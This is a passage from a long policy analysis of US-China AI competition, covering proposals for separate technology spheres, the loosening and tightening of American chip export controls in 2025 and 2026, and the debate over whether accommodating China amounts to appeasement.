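More writers forecast separate spheres than advocate them. *The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton et al., 2026), a Boston Consulting Group article, describes the American and Chinese stacks as "increasingly incompatible" and says that companies and governments may have to choose between them. The Ideas Letter's *Spheres of Illusion* (2026) quotes a broader prediction in which the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere and the Middle East while China dominates East and Southeast Asia. The Qatar deal fits that prediction, but the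 Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, do not.

Trump's AI policy mostly points away from dividing the world into spheres, although his deal-making with Xi has led some commentators to suspect that he is already doing so. The export programme has no list of countries to leave to China, and the State Department has drafted a letter telling 35 governments to pick a side. The letter is about Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips, minerals and AI that about two dozen countries have joined. It says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", so members cannot also belong to conflicting initiatives, which plainly means the rival organisation that China launched in July 2026.

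Reuters saw only an undated draft, while Caixin Global reports that Singapore received such a letter in August. Either way, a government that wanted tacit spheres would have little reason to write one. Washington has also reacted with alarm to the membership of Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both groups and so a natural place to show tolerance.

### Objections and replies

Many third countries want both stacks. Wong and colleagues urge Southeast Asian governments to resist choosing between them, because American supply is uncertain and Chinese models are cheap. Edelman heard similar worries from Europeans, who fear that Washington might cut off their access but don't want to rely on Chinese infrastructure either. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, argues that no other state can secure every layer of the stack, so each must choose between forms of "managed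 dependency". With two suppliers, such a state can at least turn to one if the other threatens it.

A defender of tacit spheres can reply that the restraint binds only Washington and Beijing. Malaysia could go on buying from both, and neither would punish it. This is a good answer, but if nobody controls Malaysia's choices, the arrangement is closer to mutual tolerance than to a sphere of influence. The version that third countries could accept would therefore give the great powers much less than Kennan had in mind.

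Taiwan is a harder problem. If the boundary is geographic, the island falls in China's sphere along with the plants that make Nvidia's chips, and Washington would depend on Beijing for the hardware its own sphere needs. Defenders can answer that a technological sphere need not be geographic and could exclude Taiwan. China might also be unable to run the plants if it seized them, since they need Dutch lithography machines. But Beijing might take a concession elsewhere in Asia as a sign that Washington would give way on Taiwan too. Allison gives it some reason to, because he doubts that the United States should automatically fight if a Taiwanese move towards independence provoked a Chinese attack.

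Spheres can also harden into blocs. *Don't Let Great Powers Carve Up the World*, a 2020 reply to Allison, rejects the division, and Allison's own history gives that position some support. Once Bohlen accepted that there were two worlds, he recommended uniting the non-Soviet one economically, financially and eventually militarily. Caixin Global warns that AI could end up with duplicated infrastructure and two sets of standards without either side becoming safer.

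The best reply is that blocs are forming anyway. Washington assured Singapore in May 2026 that joining Pax Silica did not mean choosing between the two powers, but by August it was at least drafting a demand to choose. Competition for members produced that demand, and a tacit agreement to stop competing for some countries would remove part of the motive for it. The agreement might not last, though, because a country that neither power is competing for now could later find a large deposit of rare earths.

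### The price for each capital

Washington would have to give up Sacks's 80 per cent goal and let some governments build on Chinese AI, even where they used it for surveillance and censorship. It could condemn those governments, but punishing them for buying Chinese technology would break the bargain. Washington would also have to become a more dependable supplier, because countries on the American side will want a Chinese model in reserve as long as one order from the Commerce Department can cut them off.

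Beijing would have to leave American chips and cloud services alone in places such as the Gulf. It would also have to accept that Southeast Asia is not automatically in its sphere and that the arrangement does not settle Taiwan's future. Chinese companies could hardly keep open-weight models out of the American sphere unless they stopped publishing them, so the two governments would do better to ignore downloads and apply the boundary to things they can see and control, such as chip sales, data centres and state-subsidised deals.

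## Loosening the chip controls: the argument and the record of 2025 and 2026

Washington can change chip sales faster than any other part of the rivalry, because it can license more exports without needing anything from Beijing. It did so in 2025 and 2026, then reversed some of that loosening. No other proposal for accommodating China on AI has come close to being tested, although the Trump administration pursued this one mostly for trade and revenue.

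### The case for selling China more chips

Paul Triolo's argument in The Cairo Review starts with what Beijing is likely to infer from American chip controls. Compute governance, which uses control over chips and data centres to monitor or limit AI developers, began as a way to keep dangerous AI from anyone who might misuse it. From 2022 American officials applied it mainly to China, while people around them talked about the decisive advantage that whoever reached AGI first would gain. Triolo says the companies that build China's best models are civilian, with few or no military links. If he is right, Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to hold back the whole country.

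Triolo also argues that the controls give companies that can't count on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, a reason to help Huawei build a Chinese alternative. Beijing can retaliate too, and by May 2025 it had restricted critical minerals and rare earths that foreign carmakers need. Triolo thinks the controls also block progress on AI safety, since no international rules will work without China. He even sees a danger to Taiwan, which Beijing might move against if it believed that American companies were nearing AGI with chips made there.

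His fairly narrow remedy is for Washington to open a dialogue with Beijing about AGI and, to build confidence, ease controls on chips for inference (running models that are already trained). The chip concession is bigger than it sounds, because reasoning models and AI agents depend heavily on inference.

Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. Controls could offend Beijing and still slow Chinese AI, or they could speed up Huawei's progress without making talks harder.

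### The commercial case

Nvidia and some American officials also want to sell chips to China, for different reasons. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in August 2025 that "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy", according to Fortune (2025). A month earlier Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said on CNBC that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. A company that writes its software for Nvidia's chips will probably keep buying them, and Huawei will lose customers it needs in order to improve.

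Triolo and Lutnick would approve some of the same sales, but for opposite reasons. Triolo wants China to feel less threatened, while Lutnick said on television that he wants it to become dependent, which is what Beijing fears. A Chinese official deciding whether to allow an order could treat that remark as a good reason to refuse.

### Mallaby against McGuire

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations supported the controls in 2022 but began to doubt them after DeepSeek's success and a trip to China. In the Council's 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he put his objections to his colleague Chris McGuire, who had worked on chip policy in Biden's White House.

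Mallaby's simplest objection was that China can get around the controls. McGuire agreed that Chinese companies were smuggling chips, and that no law then stopped DeepSeek from training a model entirely on American cloud services. But he expects the controls to hurt China more each year, because every generation of models needs more chips. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028, China might be unable to complete a frontier training run in a reasonable time if the United States doesn't sell it many chips. Triolo expects the opposite. He notes that some supporters of the controls now say the policy could take a decade to produce a clear advantage, and he expects both AGI and a much stronger Chinese chip industry before then.

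Mallaby also thinks that many supporters in Silicon Valley misunderstood the race. The head of one major AI company told him that slowing China for three or four years would be enough, because by then AI would be improving itself and the race would be over. Mallaby answers that businesses take a long time to put AI to work. A law firm, for example, needs its clients' consent and protection against hackers. A country that is good at deploying AI might overcome a lag of three to six months. McGuire replied that the Biden team had never relied on an intelligence explosion. He said that faster deployment in China would be another reason to stay ahead in models, and that no skill in deployment would make up for a lag of 18 to 24 months.

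They disagreed most about what the United States had lost by imposing the controls. Mallaby thinks Washington could have treated terrorists and rogue states as the main danger and recruited China to help keep AI from them, but it made China the adversary instead. He would now like the two countries to limit powerful open-weight models together and supply safer AI to everyone else, much as the nuclear powers offered civilian reactors to countries that renounced nuclear weapons.

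McGuire said the Biden team had considered a joint approach and rejected it because they thought they could win a lasting lead and did not expect Beijing to negotiate in good faith. He also pointed out that Washington and Moscow had quietly cooperated on locks that stop a thief from setting off a nuclear weapon, while competing in nearly everything else. This example is a good reply to the claim that controls rule out all cooperation. It is weaker against Mallaby's larger bargain, because the locks did not limit either country's arsenal, whereas an agreement on open-weight models would limit what Chinese companies can sell and publish.

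### The changes in the rules, May 2025 to November 2026

The loosening began in May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework, Biden's worldwide licensing rules, and would replace them. The department took 18 months to repeal them formally.

At the same time, the administration was changing its mind about the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. It restricted H20 exports in April 2025 and began issuing licences in July. In August it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15 per cent of the proceeds. Later that month, Nvidia said the government had not published a regulation to implement the arrangement, and reported no H20 sales to China for the quarter (Fortune, 2025).

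In December 2025 Trump offered China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the government put this into effect with two measures. A rule in force from 15 January 2026 let officials decide licences for such chips case by case, instead of presuming that they would refuse them. Trump also imposed a 25 per cent duty on foreign-made chips of this class that pass through the United States to customers elsewhere. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so the government could collect its share when they entered the country. A duty may also be easier to defend in court than a cut of export sales, because the constitution forbids taxes on exports.

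Meanwhile, members of Congress were discussing limits on renting American chips through the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concluded that the two developments sent mixed signals about American aims.

By not enforcing the Diffusion Framework, the administration seemed to have let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy Nvidia's best Blackwell chips without a licence. An anonymous paper about this gap, dated 29 May 2026, was already circulating in Washington when the Commerce Department issued guidance on 31 May saying that these sales did need licences. The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* reports one industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips had been shipped this way. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because the department had already required it to get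 licences. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

The last change, on 16 November, restricted China's ability to rent AI chips in overseas data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. An expert quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never seen another agency write one of the bureau's rules. A week before the change, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). She used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing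 power from data centres in Southeast Asia and that the authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the rule's terms. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies that are headquartered or have a parent in China. Linked sites count as one data centre. The rule also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers later, and those already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. It adds licensing for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It also tightens checks on who orders chips from the factories, a weakness McGuire pointed out in May. The new limit on renting does not appear to cover data centres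 inside the United States.

### How the licensing test works

The January rule asks the exporter to prove several things before officials will consider an H200 sale on its merits.

- **Performance.** The chip must have a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The performance score is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it works on. An H200 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit figures, so it scores about 15,800.
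- **Supply.** The exporter certifies that the sale won't delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
- **Volume.** The total performance of the product sold to China and Macau can't exceed half of the total sold for use in the United States.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States checks the chips, and may test a sample of each batch.
- **Remote access.** The buyer screens everyone who will use the chips over a network, and the exporter lists remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries. Military users and blacklisted companies can't have access.

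A buyer that rents out its chips must also keep any model trained on those chips from reaching users not named in the licence. Read literally, this rule would stop a Chinese cloud company's customers from publishing open-weight models trained on licensed H200s.

The volume limit applies to each product separately. If all the chips Washington approved for China by May 2026 had been H200s, American customers would have had to receive about 1.76 million H200s. American customers are moving to newer chips, so the H200 limit will probably stop growing.

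Testing can prove that a shipment contains H200s, but not who will be using them in a Chinese data centre two years later. To establish who the users are, officials rely mostly on paperwork from the seller and buyer, who both want the deal. The supply certificate is also hard to reconcile with McGuire's observation that every American AI company is short of compute.

Oddly, the rules are also stricter on sending chips to Chinese companies abroad than to those in China. An application from Alibaba to import H200s into China could be judged on its merits, while officials would presume against sending the same chips to an Alibaba subsidiary in Malaysia. The November rule uses the same performance score and applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million points, or roughly 760 H200s, a small fraction of what Washington has approved for Tencent alone.

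### From 3.4 million chips to about 20,000

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies in the six months from December 2025, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's 4,000. Kommersant's *Министерство торговли США разрешило продать Китаю 879 тыс. ИИ-чипов Nvidia и AMD* (2026) reports that applicants had asked for 3.4 million.

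Very few H200 chips had reached China by the summer of 2026. In February, Nvidia said it had not yet earned anything from the small amounts Washington had approved (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China*). By May, Washington had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports (MLex, 2026, *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that only a very small number had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, according to an August report (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*).

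| Stage | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants asked for | 3.4 million | Kommersant |
| Washington approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 | AsiaOne |
| ByteDance and Tencent received, by mid-August 2026 | About 20,000 | Deccan Chronicle |

The known deliveries were about 2 per cent of the approvals. Firm orders would fall between the two, but there seems to be no public total for them, and applications show only what the applicants hoped to sell.

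Nvidia's accounts support the low figure. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026), H200 sales to China were less than 1 per cent of the company's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. That is under $890 million, or fewer than 36,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each. Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its August forecast, and did the same in November, though more chips may have arrived since August.

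This weakens the commercial case, because China can't become dependent on chips it doesn't import. Nvidia doesn't need the sales either. Its revenue in the quarter reported in November was $115.8 billion, 103 per cent more than a year earlier (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)). Kress said in August 2025 that the H20 might bring in up to $5 billion in a quarter, about 9 per cent of the revenue Nvidia was then forecasting. The same sum would be less than 4 per cent of its latest forecast. Supporters of sales can still say that the offer came too late, after Chinese companies had spent three years learning not to rely on American suppliers. The record doesn't refute that, but it gives little reason to expect the next offer to do better.

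### Why Beijing held back

Beijing wanted some H200s but did not want to depend on them in the long term. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said in July that Beijing meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Every large order that goes to Nvidia is one that Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker does not get. After the reversals over the H20, no Chinese company could be sure that chips licensed one year would be available the next.

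The Chinese government therefore began issuing its own import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American-approved allowance outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that the chips were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. An American licence was often of little use without Beijing's permission to bring the chips into the mainland.

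Chinese chipmakers could not fill the gap. McGuire estimated that, even on generous assumptions, Huawei would produce about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. He put Nvidia's best chip at about five times the performance of Huawei's and, based on Huawei's own plans, expected that ratio to reach 17 within two years. McGuire favours controls, and his is only one estimate, but Beijing's decision to let in any H200s suggests that it knew its companies were short of chips. James describes domestic chips as cornering the Chinese market. This is compatible with McGuire's figures, because Huawei can win most of a market that its rivals can barely enter and still supply too few chips.

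Triolo was right that China would pursue self-reliance, and controls probably strengthened its resolve. He was less accurate about how quickly production would follow. Resuming American chip sales may not weaken China's drive for self-reliance, which no longer seems to depend on what Washington does. Beijing kept pushing domestic chips after Washington had approved hundreds of thousands of American ones.

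### What happened to Chinese models

By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight models moved closer to the closed frontier between January 2025 and November 2026, despite the controls. Licensed H200s explain little of this, because the first arrived only in the summer of 2026 and 20,000 of them could not have done much for an entire industry. Foreign data centres probably mattered more. If the industry source's estimate is right, Chinese companies' subsidiaries obtained at least ten times as many chips through the gap in the rules as ByteDance and Tencent are known to have received under licence, and Blackwell chips are better than H200s. That gap may therefore have loosened the controls more than anything Washington announced in 2025 and 2026. Chinese companies also smuggled chips, rented them and distilled American models.

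This complicates the evidence for both camps. Chinese AI companies had many American chips, so critics can't say that they kept pace without them. Nor can supporters blame the failure of strict controls solely on the officials who loosened them, since Chinese companies were already renting and smuggling chips and DeepSeek had produced an impressive model before May 2025. McGuire's claim that compute limits Chinese developers holds up fairly well. The developers say so, and Beijing's decision to ease a training bottleneck also suggests it. His claim that the controls will eventually stop China from training frontier models is still a forecast.

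*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American policy changed how Chinese developers work. It counts forks of projects related to language models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, around major American policy events. A fork is a copy that a developer makes to change or build on a project. Chinese projects gained an average of 0.143 forks a week and American ones 0.012, a difference of 0.131, or about one extra fork a week for every seven Chinese projects. The difference was largest around controls that directly restricted chips. After October 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently.

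These results fit Triolo's argument that pressure makes China adapt, but they are only correlational. Beijing was already encouraging open-source software, and ChatGPT appeared a month after the first controls, which would have drawn developers to language models anyway. Forks also measure developers' interest better than their ability. The research on efficiency is more worrying for supporters of controls, because methods that save Chinese developers compute will still do so after the chips arrive. But developers who need less compute can also do more with a large supply, so this research doesn't prove that the controls backfired.

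### Whether Beijing gave anything in return

Washington asked only for money in return for allowing sales of the H200 chip to China. It did not ask Beijing to limit military AI, allow inspections of models or promise to report accidents, and Beijing does not appear to have offered any of these. Bessent later kept chip controls out of his proposal on AI incidents.

One other export control did become part of a bargain. In late 2025 the Commerce Department postponed its Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, after a deal with China (MLex's *US delays new export control restrictions after China deal*). The rule would have extended American blacklists to subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies. The deal was part of the trade truce that followed Beijing's restrictions on critical minerals. Triolo's warning about retaliation therefore holds up better than most of his argument,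 but his opponents can cite the same episode as evidence that Beijing has learned to use its minerals to win concessions.

His claim that the controls poison safety talks is harder to support. The Geneva talks and the Lima statement of 2024 both came while American controls were in force. The new AI dialogue followed the H200 offer by several months, but by May 2026 both governments also had Mythos Preview to worry about. The rule on overseas data centres took effect the same day Trump and Xi endorsed minimum guardrails in Shenzhen. None of this shows that Beijing would refuse a deeper agreement on AI because of the controls, or that it would accept one without them. The promised November exchange apparently did not take place, which could be a reaction to the new rule or unrelated to it.

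### What a bargain over chips would need

A trade-driven loosening is a poor test of whether concessions on chips could secure restraint, because nobody made restraint a condition. A fair test would tie a specific concession to a specific commitment. For example, Washington might license 100,000 inference chips a year if Beijing agreed in writing to report specified AI accidents within a set time. Both governments would publish the dates, and Washington would suspend the licences if Beijing broke its promise. Washington would also have to honour its side of the deal if Beijing complied, which two years of reversals have made harder to believe.

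Beijing has been limiting its own companies' chip imports, so more H200s may not be worth much to it in a bargain, particularly if the chips have to stay in Hong Kong. A government set on making its own chips would probably value access to chipmaking machines more. McGuire regards those machines, which come mainly from five American, Dutch and Japanese companies, as the foundation of the whole system of controls. Selling them would also be far riskier, because Washington could stop chip sales if the bargain failed, but a factory that already had the machines would keep making chips.

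## The objection that accommodation is appeasement

Appeasement once meant calming a rival by meeting some of its demands. After 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, it came to mean rewarding an aggressor who will soon want more. Many supporters of AI primacy think accommodating China would be appeasement in the later sense. The H200 offer helped their case because it required nothing of Beijing, but they had first made the argument against a much milder policy.

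### The argument for winning

Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, attacked Biden's policy of managed competition in *No Substitute for Victory* (2024). They wrote that the United States "shouldn't manage the competition with China; it should win it".

Their first claim is that Beijing's aims are not limited. China supports Russia, Iran and North Korea, and it more than doubled its nuclear arsenal between 2020 and 2024. They conclude that China isn't aiming for a stalemate.

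Gallagher and Pottinger also claim that Beijing sees conciliation as weakness. A few months after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, Biden began sending cabinet-level officials to China, five of them by August. By their account, he got only a promise to resume military talks that Beijing had suspended, a dialogue on AI, and tentative help against fentanyl in return. After Hamas attacked Israel that autumn, they say, China gave it diplomatic cover.

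Their third claim comes from Richard Pipes, a historian who worked on Soviet policy for Reagan. Pipes thought the Soviet regime would become less aggressive only when it failed and began to worry about its ability to govern. Gallagher and Pottinger think the same of China, so they want Washington to avoid adding to the party's power or confidence. They would still negotiate, but only after rearming. They repeated in The Washington Post's *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024) that they do not advocate regime change. However, their definition of victory looked a lot like it to many readers, according to ChinaTalk's *What’s the Endgame for US-China?*.

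Pottinger applied the argument to AI in his January 2026 testimony to Congress, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*. He said H200 chips would help China with nuclear weapons, cyberwarfare and autonomous drones, among other things. He also rejected Lutnick's hope of getting Chinese developers addicted to American chips, quoting Wei Shaojun of China's semiconductor industry association. Wei had said that the purpose of importing technology was to catch up, which could eventually lead to "taking the lead". If so, the sales help China become independent of American suppliers. Even if Washington later stopped the sales, Chinese companies would keep the models they had already trained on the chips.

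Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, extend the objection to agreements. American law would make American companies obey an AI treaty, they argue, while the party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that inspectors could not count AI models as they count missiles, since the same model has both civilian and hostile uses. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of their article.)

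Some Democrats agree with part of this objection. Ely Ratner, who ran Indo-Pacific policy at Biden's Pentagon, thinks the Trump administration is wrong to expect that backing off will produce "reciprocal restraint" (Ratner 2026, *Trump’s strategy of accommodation with China is a historic mistake*).

### Three replies and a rejoinder

*Foreign Affairs* published three replies to Gallagher and Pottinger, together with their answer, as *What Does America Want From China?* (2024).

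Rush Doshi, who had recently left Biden's National Security Council, shares much of their view of Beijing but thinks they are betting on the collapse of Communist Party rule. China's leaders would have little reason for restraint if they believed Washington wanted total victory. Even if the party fell, its successor might be no gentler, as Russia under Putin shows.

Doshi defends managed competition without accepting accommodation. He wants "tactical reassurance", in which officials meet to explain the purpose and limits of particular American measures. They can explain a chip control without loosening it. He points out that while Biden's officials were talking to Beijing, they tightened the chip controls, began screening American investment in China, and blacklisted more Chinese companies than the first Trump administration had.

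Gallagher and Pottinger answered by quoting Doshi's own book, *The Long Game*, which says that China has often repaid accommodation with "eventual hostility or more expansive claims", and asked why he expected anything different now. The quotation is a problem for anyone who wants to sell China chips or concede it a sphere of influence, but less so for Doshi, who was proposing neither. His list of tougher measures also weakens their account of 2023. If Washington was mostly adding pressure, Chinese hostility in those years is poor evidence of how Beijing responds to concessions.

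Jessica Chen Weiss, a China scholar, and James Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state, argued in *The Perils of Estrangement* that outside pressure often strengthens authoritarian rulers. They doubted that the leaders of a nuclear power would give up without a fight. Gallagher and Pottinger replied that Xi had already started a cold war. They also seized on Weiss and Steinberg's remark that China's economic troubles had helped create a chance for steadier relations, which is roughly what Pipes would have predicted.

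Paul Heer, formerly the top American intelligence analyst for East Asia, disagreed most with Gallagher and Pottinger. He accepts that Beijing pursues power ruthlessly, but thinks it regards global hegemony as too burdensome and probably out of reach. He argues that American talk of an existential struggle helps explain why Chinese leaders see one too. Gallagher and Pottinger replied that those leaders feared the United States even during the decades when it was helping China grow. This is a good answer to the claim that hawkish speeches caused the fear, though speeches could still make it worse.

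Their reliance on Pipes is less convincing. Weakness may have made the Soviet Union easier to live with in the 1980s, but it does not reliably have that effect on communist dictatorships. China entered the Korean War in 1950, when the People's Republic was a year old and far weaker than it is now, and North Korea has been poor and dangerous for decades. The two sides also dispute whether détente with Moscow failed.

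### Two kinds of rival

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why such debates are hard to settle. He described two accounts of how wars start, and they lead to opposite advice.

In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and looks for signs that others will let it. Concessions encourage it, so its opponents should stand firm. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but the security dilemma leads each to see the other's weapons as preparation for attack. Firmness then confirms the other side's fears, while reassurance can calm them. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, governments in both models cause war by adopting policies that they wrongly expect will make the other side comply.

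Gallagher and Pottinger assume that Beijing is an ambitious rival. Heer assumes something close to a frightened one, and the restraint school usually starts from fear too. Doshi combines the two views, which is reasonable if Beijing is both ambitious and frightened.

The models can also overlap. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a rival that has been appeased in the past and concludes that its opponent is a coward. The rival begins to bully the opponent, and a conflict starts when the opponent resists. A concession that looks like fear can therefore backfire even with a rival whose aims are modest.

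Nobody in Washington knows for certain which kind of rival China is, so it matters how much a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that China's aims are limited. Suppose a concession gains the United States *G* if they are and loses it *L* if they are not. It is worth making if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 40, Washington should be at least 80 per cent sure. If it could withdraw the concession after suffering only a quarter of the damage, *L* would fall to 10 and the threshold to 50 per cent. A hawk and a dove could both support a concession that can be withdrawn this early. Someone who thinks a lead in AI could be decisive will set *L* so high that almost no assurance about Chinese intentions would justify an irreversible concession.

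### Munich, and Britain's retreat from the Americas

Moritz Graefrath of Defense Priorities, a restraint think tank, argues in *Accommodation* (2026) that concessions work best when a rival has limited aims and cares much more about the disputed issue than the conceding state does. It also helps if the terms are reciprocal or reversible, and if the conceding state stays strong enough to change course.

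The Munich agreement failed nearly all of these tests. Hitler's aims went far beyond the Sudetenland, the border region he demanded in September 1938. Czechoslovakia, which had no seat at the conference, lost its mountain fortifications along with the territory. Britain received little more than a promise of peace. Six months later German troops occupied Prague and took over the Czech arms industry, whose tanks Germany used against France in 1940. Chamberlain's defenders say the delay let Britain build fighters and radar, but Germany also used the time to arm.

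Britain's accommodation of the United States around 1900 went much better. In 1896 London gave in to American demands to arbitrate the border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to an equal say over any canal across Central America. In 1903 a British judge sided with the Americans over Alaska's border with Canada. The Royal Navy then withdrew most of its ships from the Americas and concentrated on Germany. The two countries did not go to war over any of this, and in 1917 they became allies.

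The United States cared far more about the Caribbean than Britain did, and it did not go on to demand Canada. It also kept its main promise in return, to open the canal to all countries on equal terms. Congress exempted American coastal shipping from the tolls in 1912 but repealed the exemption in 1914 after Britain protested. But Britain could not easily have taken back what it conceded. The policy succeeded largely because the British had judged American aims correctly.

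Britain's accommodation of the United States has limits as a model for Washington. The two countries shared a language and had elected governments, which made American power less frightening to the British. The accommodation also kept the peace but did not preserve British primacy. Britain gave up its position in the Americas, and the United States later overtook it almost everywhere else.

Graefrath's other example is closer to a guardrail. In June 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless another country did. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline ten days later and soon afterwards signed a treaty banning such tests. Atmospheric explosions are hard to hide, and Kennedy could have resumed testing if the Soviets had.

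### Whether China meets the conditions

Graefrath thinks China's aims are limited and wants Washington to renounce any intention of defending Taiwan. He relies partly on a study of Chinese rhetoric by David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, *What Does China Want?*, which found little support for the idea that Beijing sees Taiwan as a stepping stone to further expansion. Doshi and others dispute the study in *Correspondence*, a set of letters to the journal that published it. According to ChinaMed's (2026) summary, one letter objects that counting certain words misses the euphemisms Beijing uses to attack the United States.

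Even if Kang and his colleagues are right about territory, a government with no designs on Japan could still want to lead the world in AI. The condition about unequal stakes is also harder to meet for AI. Graefrath can argue that Taiwan matters more to Beijing than to Washington, but both governments regard AI as vital. His argument therefore supports concessions over Taiwan better than over chips.

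The proposals differ a good deal in how much they would expose Washington if it judged China wrongly.

| Proposal | What China would gain | Whether Washington could take it back | What Beijing would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed competition | Recognition, and fewer technology restrictions outside essential fields | Mostly, since much of it consists of statements | Less hacking and less military pressure |
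| Guardrails | Warning of accidents, and limits on American weapons | Yes, by leaving the agreement | The same warnings and limits |
| Rough parity | Less fear of a decisive American lead | Only if American companies could make up lost time | No secret attempt to pull ahead |
| Separate spheres | Customers, data centres and influence over standards | Slowly, if at all | To leave some markets to the United States |
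| Chip sales | Computing power, and the models trained with it | Future sales, but not delivered chips | Nothing, under the H200 offer |

Guardrails require the smallest concessions. If China joined the incident channel and then hid its accidents, the United States would be roughly where it would have been without the channel, except that it would have disclosed some embarrassing failures. Dodge and Hochberg's warning about cheating applies much better to a promise to keep humans in charge of weapons, because the Pentagon's lawyers would probably enforce that promise while Chinese commanders could break it without being detected.

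Separate spheres come closest to Munich in one respect, because two great powers would be settling matters for countries that had no part in the negotiations. The concession would also be slow to undo, since a government that had built its ministries' systems on Huawei hardware could not quickly switch back if American policy changed.

Chips are an intermediate case. They age, so selling them is less permanent than surrendering territory, but the models trained on them and the engineering experience gained outlast them. The damage also depends on quantity. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) complained that Washington had got little in return for the H200, yet expected the deal not to change China's computing power fundamentally. That expectation looks right so far, because few H200s are known to have arrived, but it would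 have been much harder to defend if China had imported every chip Washington approved.

Some conservatives defend Trump's policy as a "tactical détente" that gives the United States time to strengthen its military and reduce its dependence on Chinese supplies, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties*. This resembles the best defence of Chamberlain, and it depends on which side uses the time better. Supplying China with advanced chips weakens the argument, because the chips help China use the time better too. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, warns that Washington may be giving up a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability.

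### Chinese conduct that would count

According to the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study guide to writings on strategy, Jervis advised people in debates like this one to ask what behaviour by the adversary would bear on their view. Hawks and doves both need this advice because each camp can explain either cooperation or hostility from Beijing without changing its view. If Beijing cooperates, hawks can credit pressure and doves can credit reassurance. If it turns hostile, hawks can say American weakness emboldened it, while doves can say Washington provoked it.

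The events of 2025 fit both accounts. Washington lifted its ban on sales of H20 chips that summer, as Foreign Affairs' *How Xi Played Trump* recounts, and in October Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths. A hawk would see a concession followed by aggression. But the Commerce Department had issued its Affiliates Rule on blacklisted companies' subsidiaries less than two weeks before Beijing acted, so a believer in the spiral model would see the rare earth controls as retaliation.

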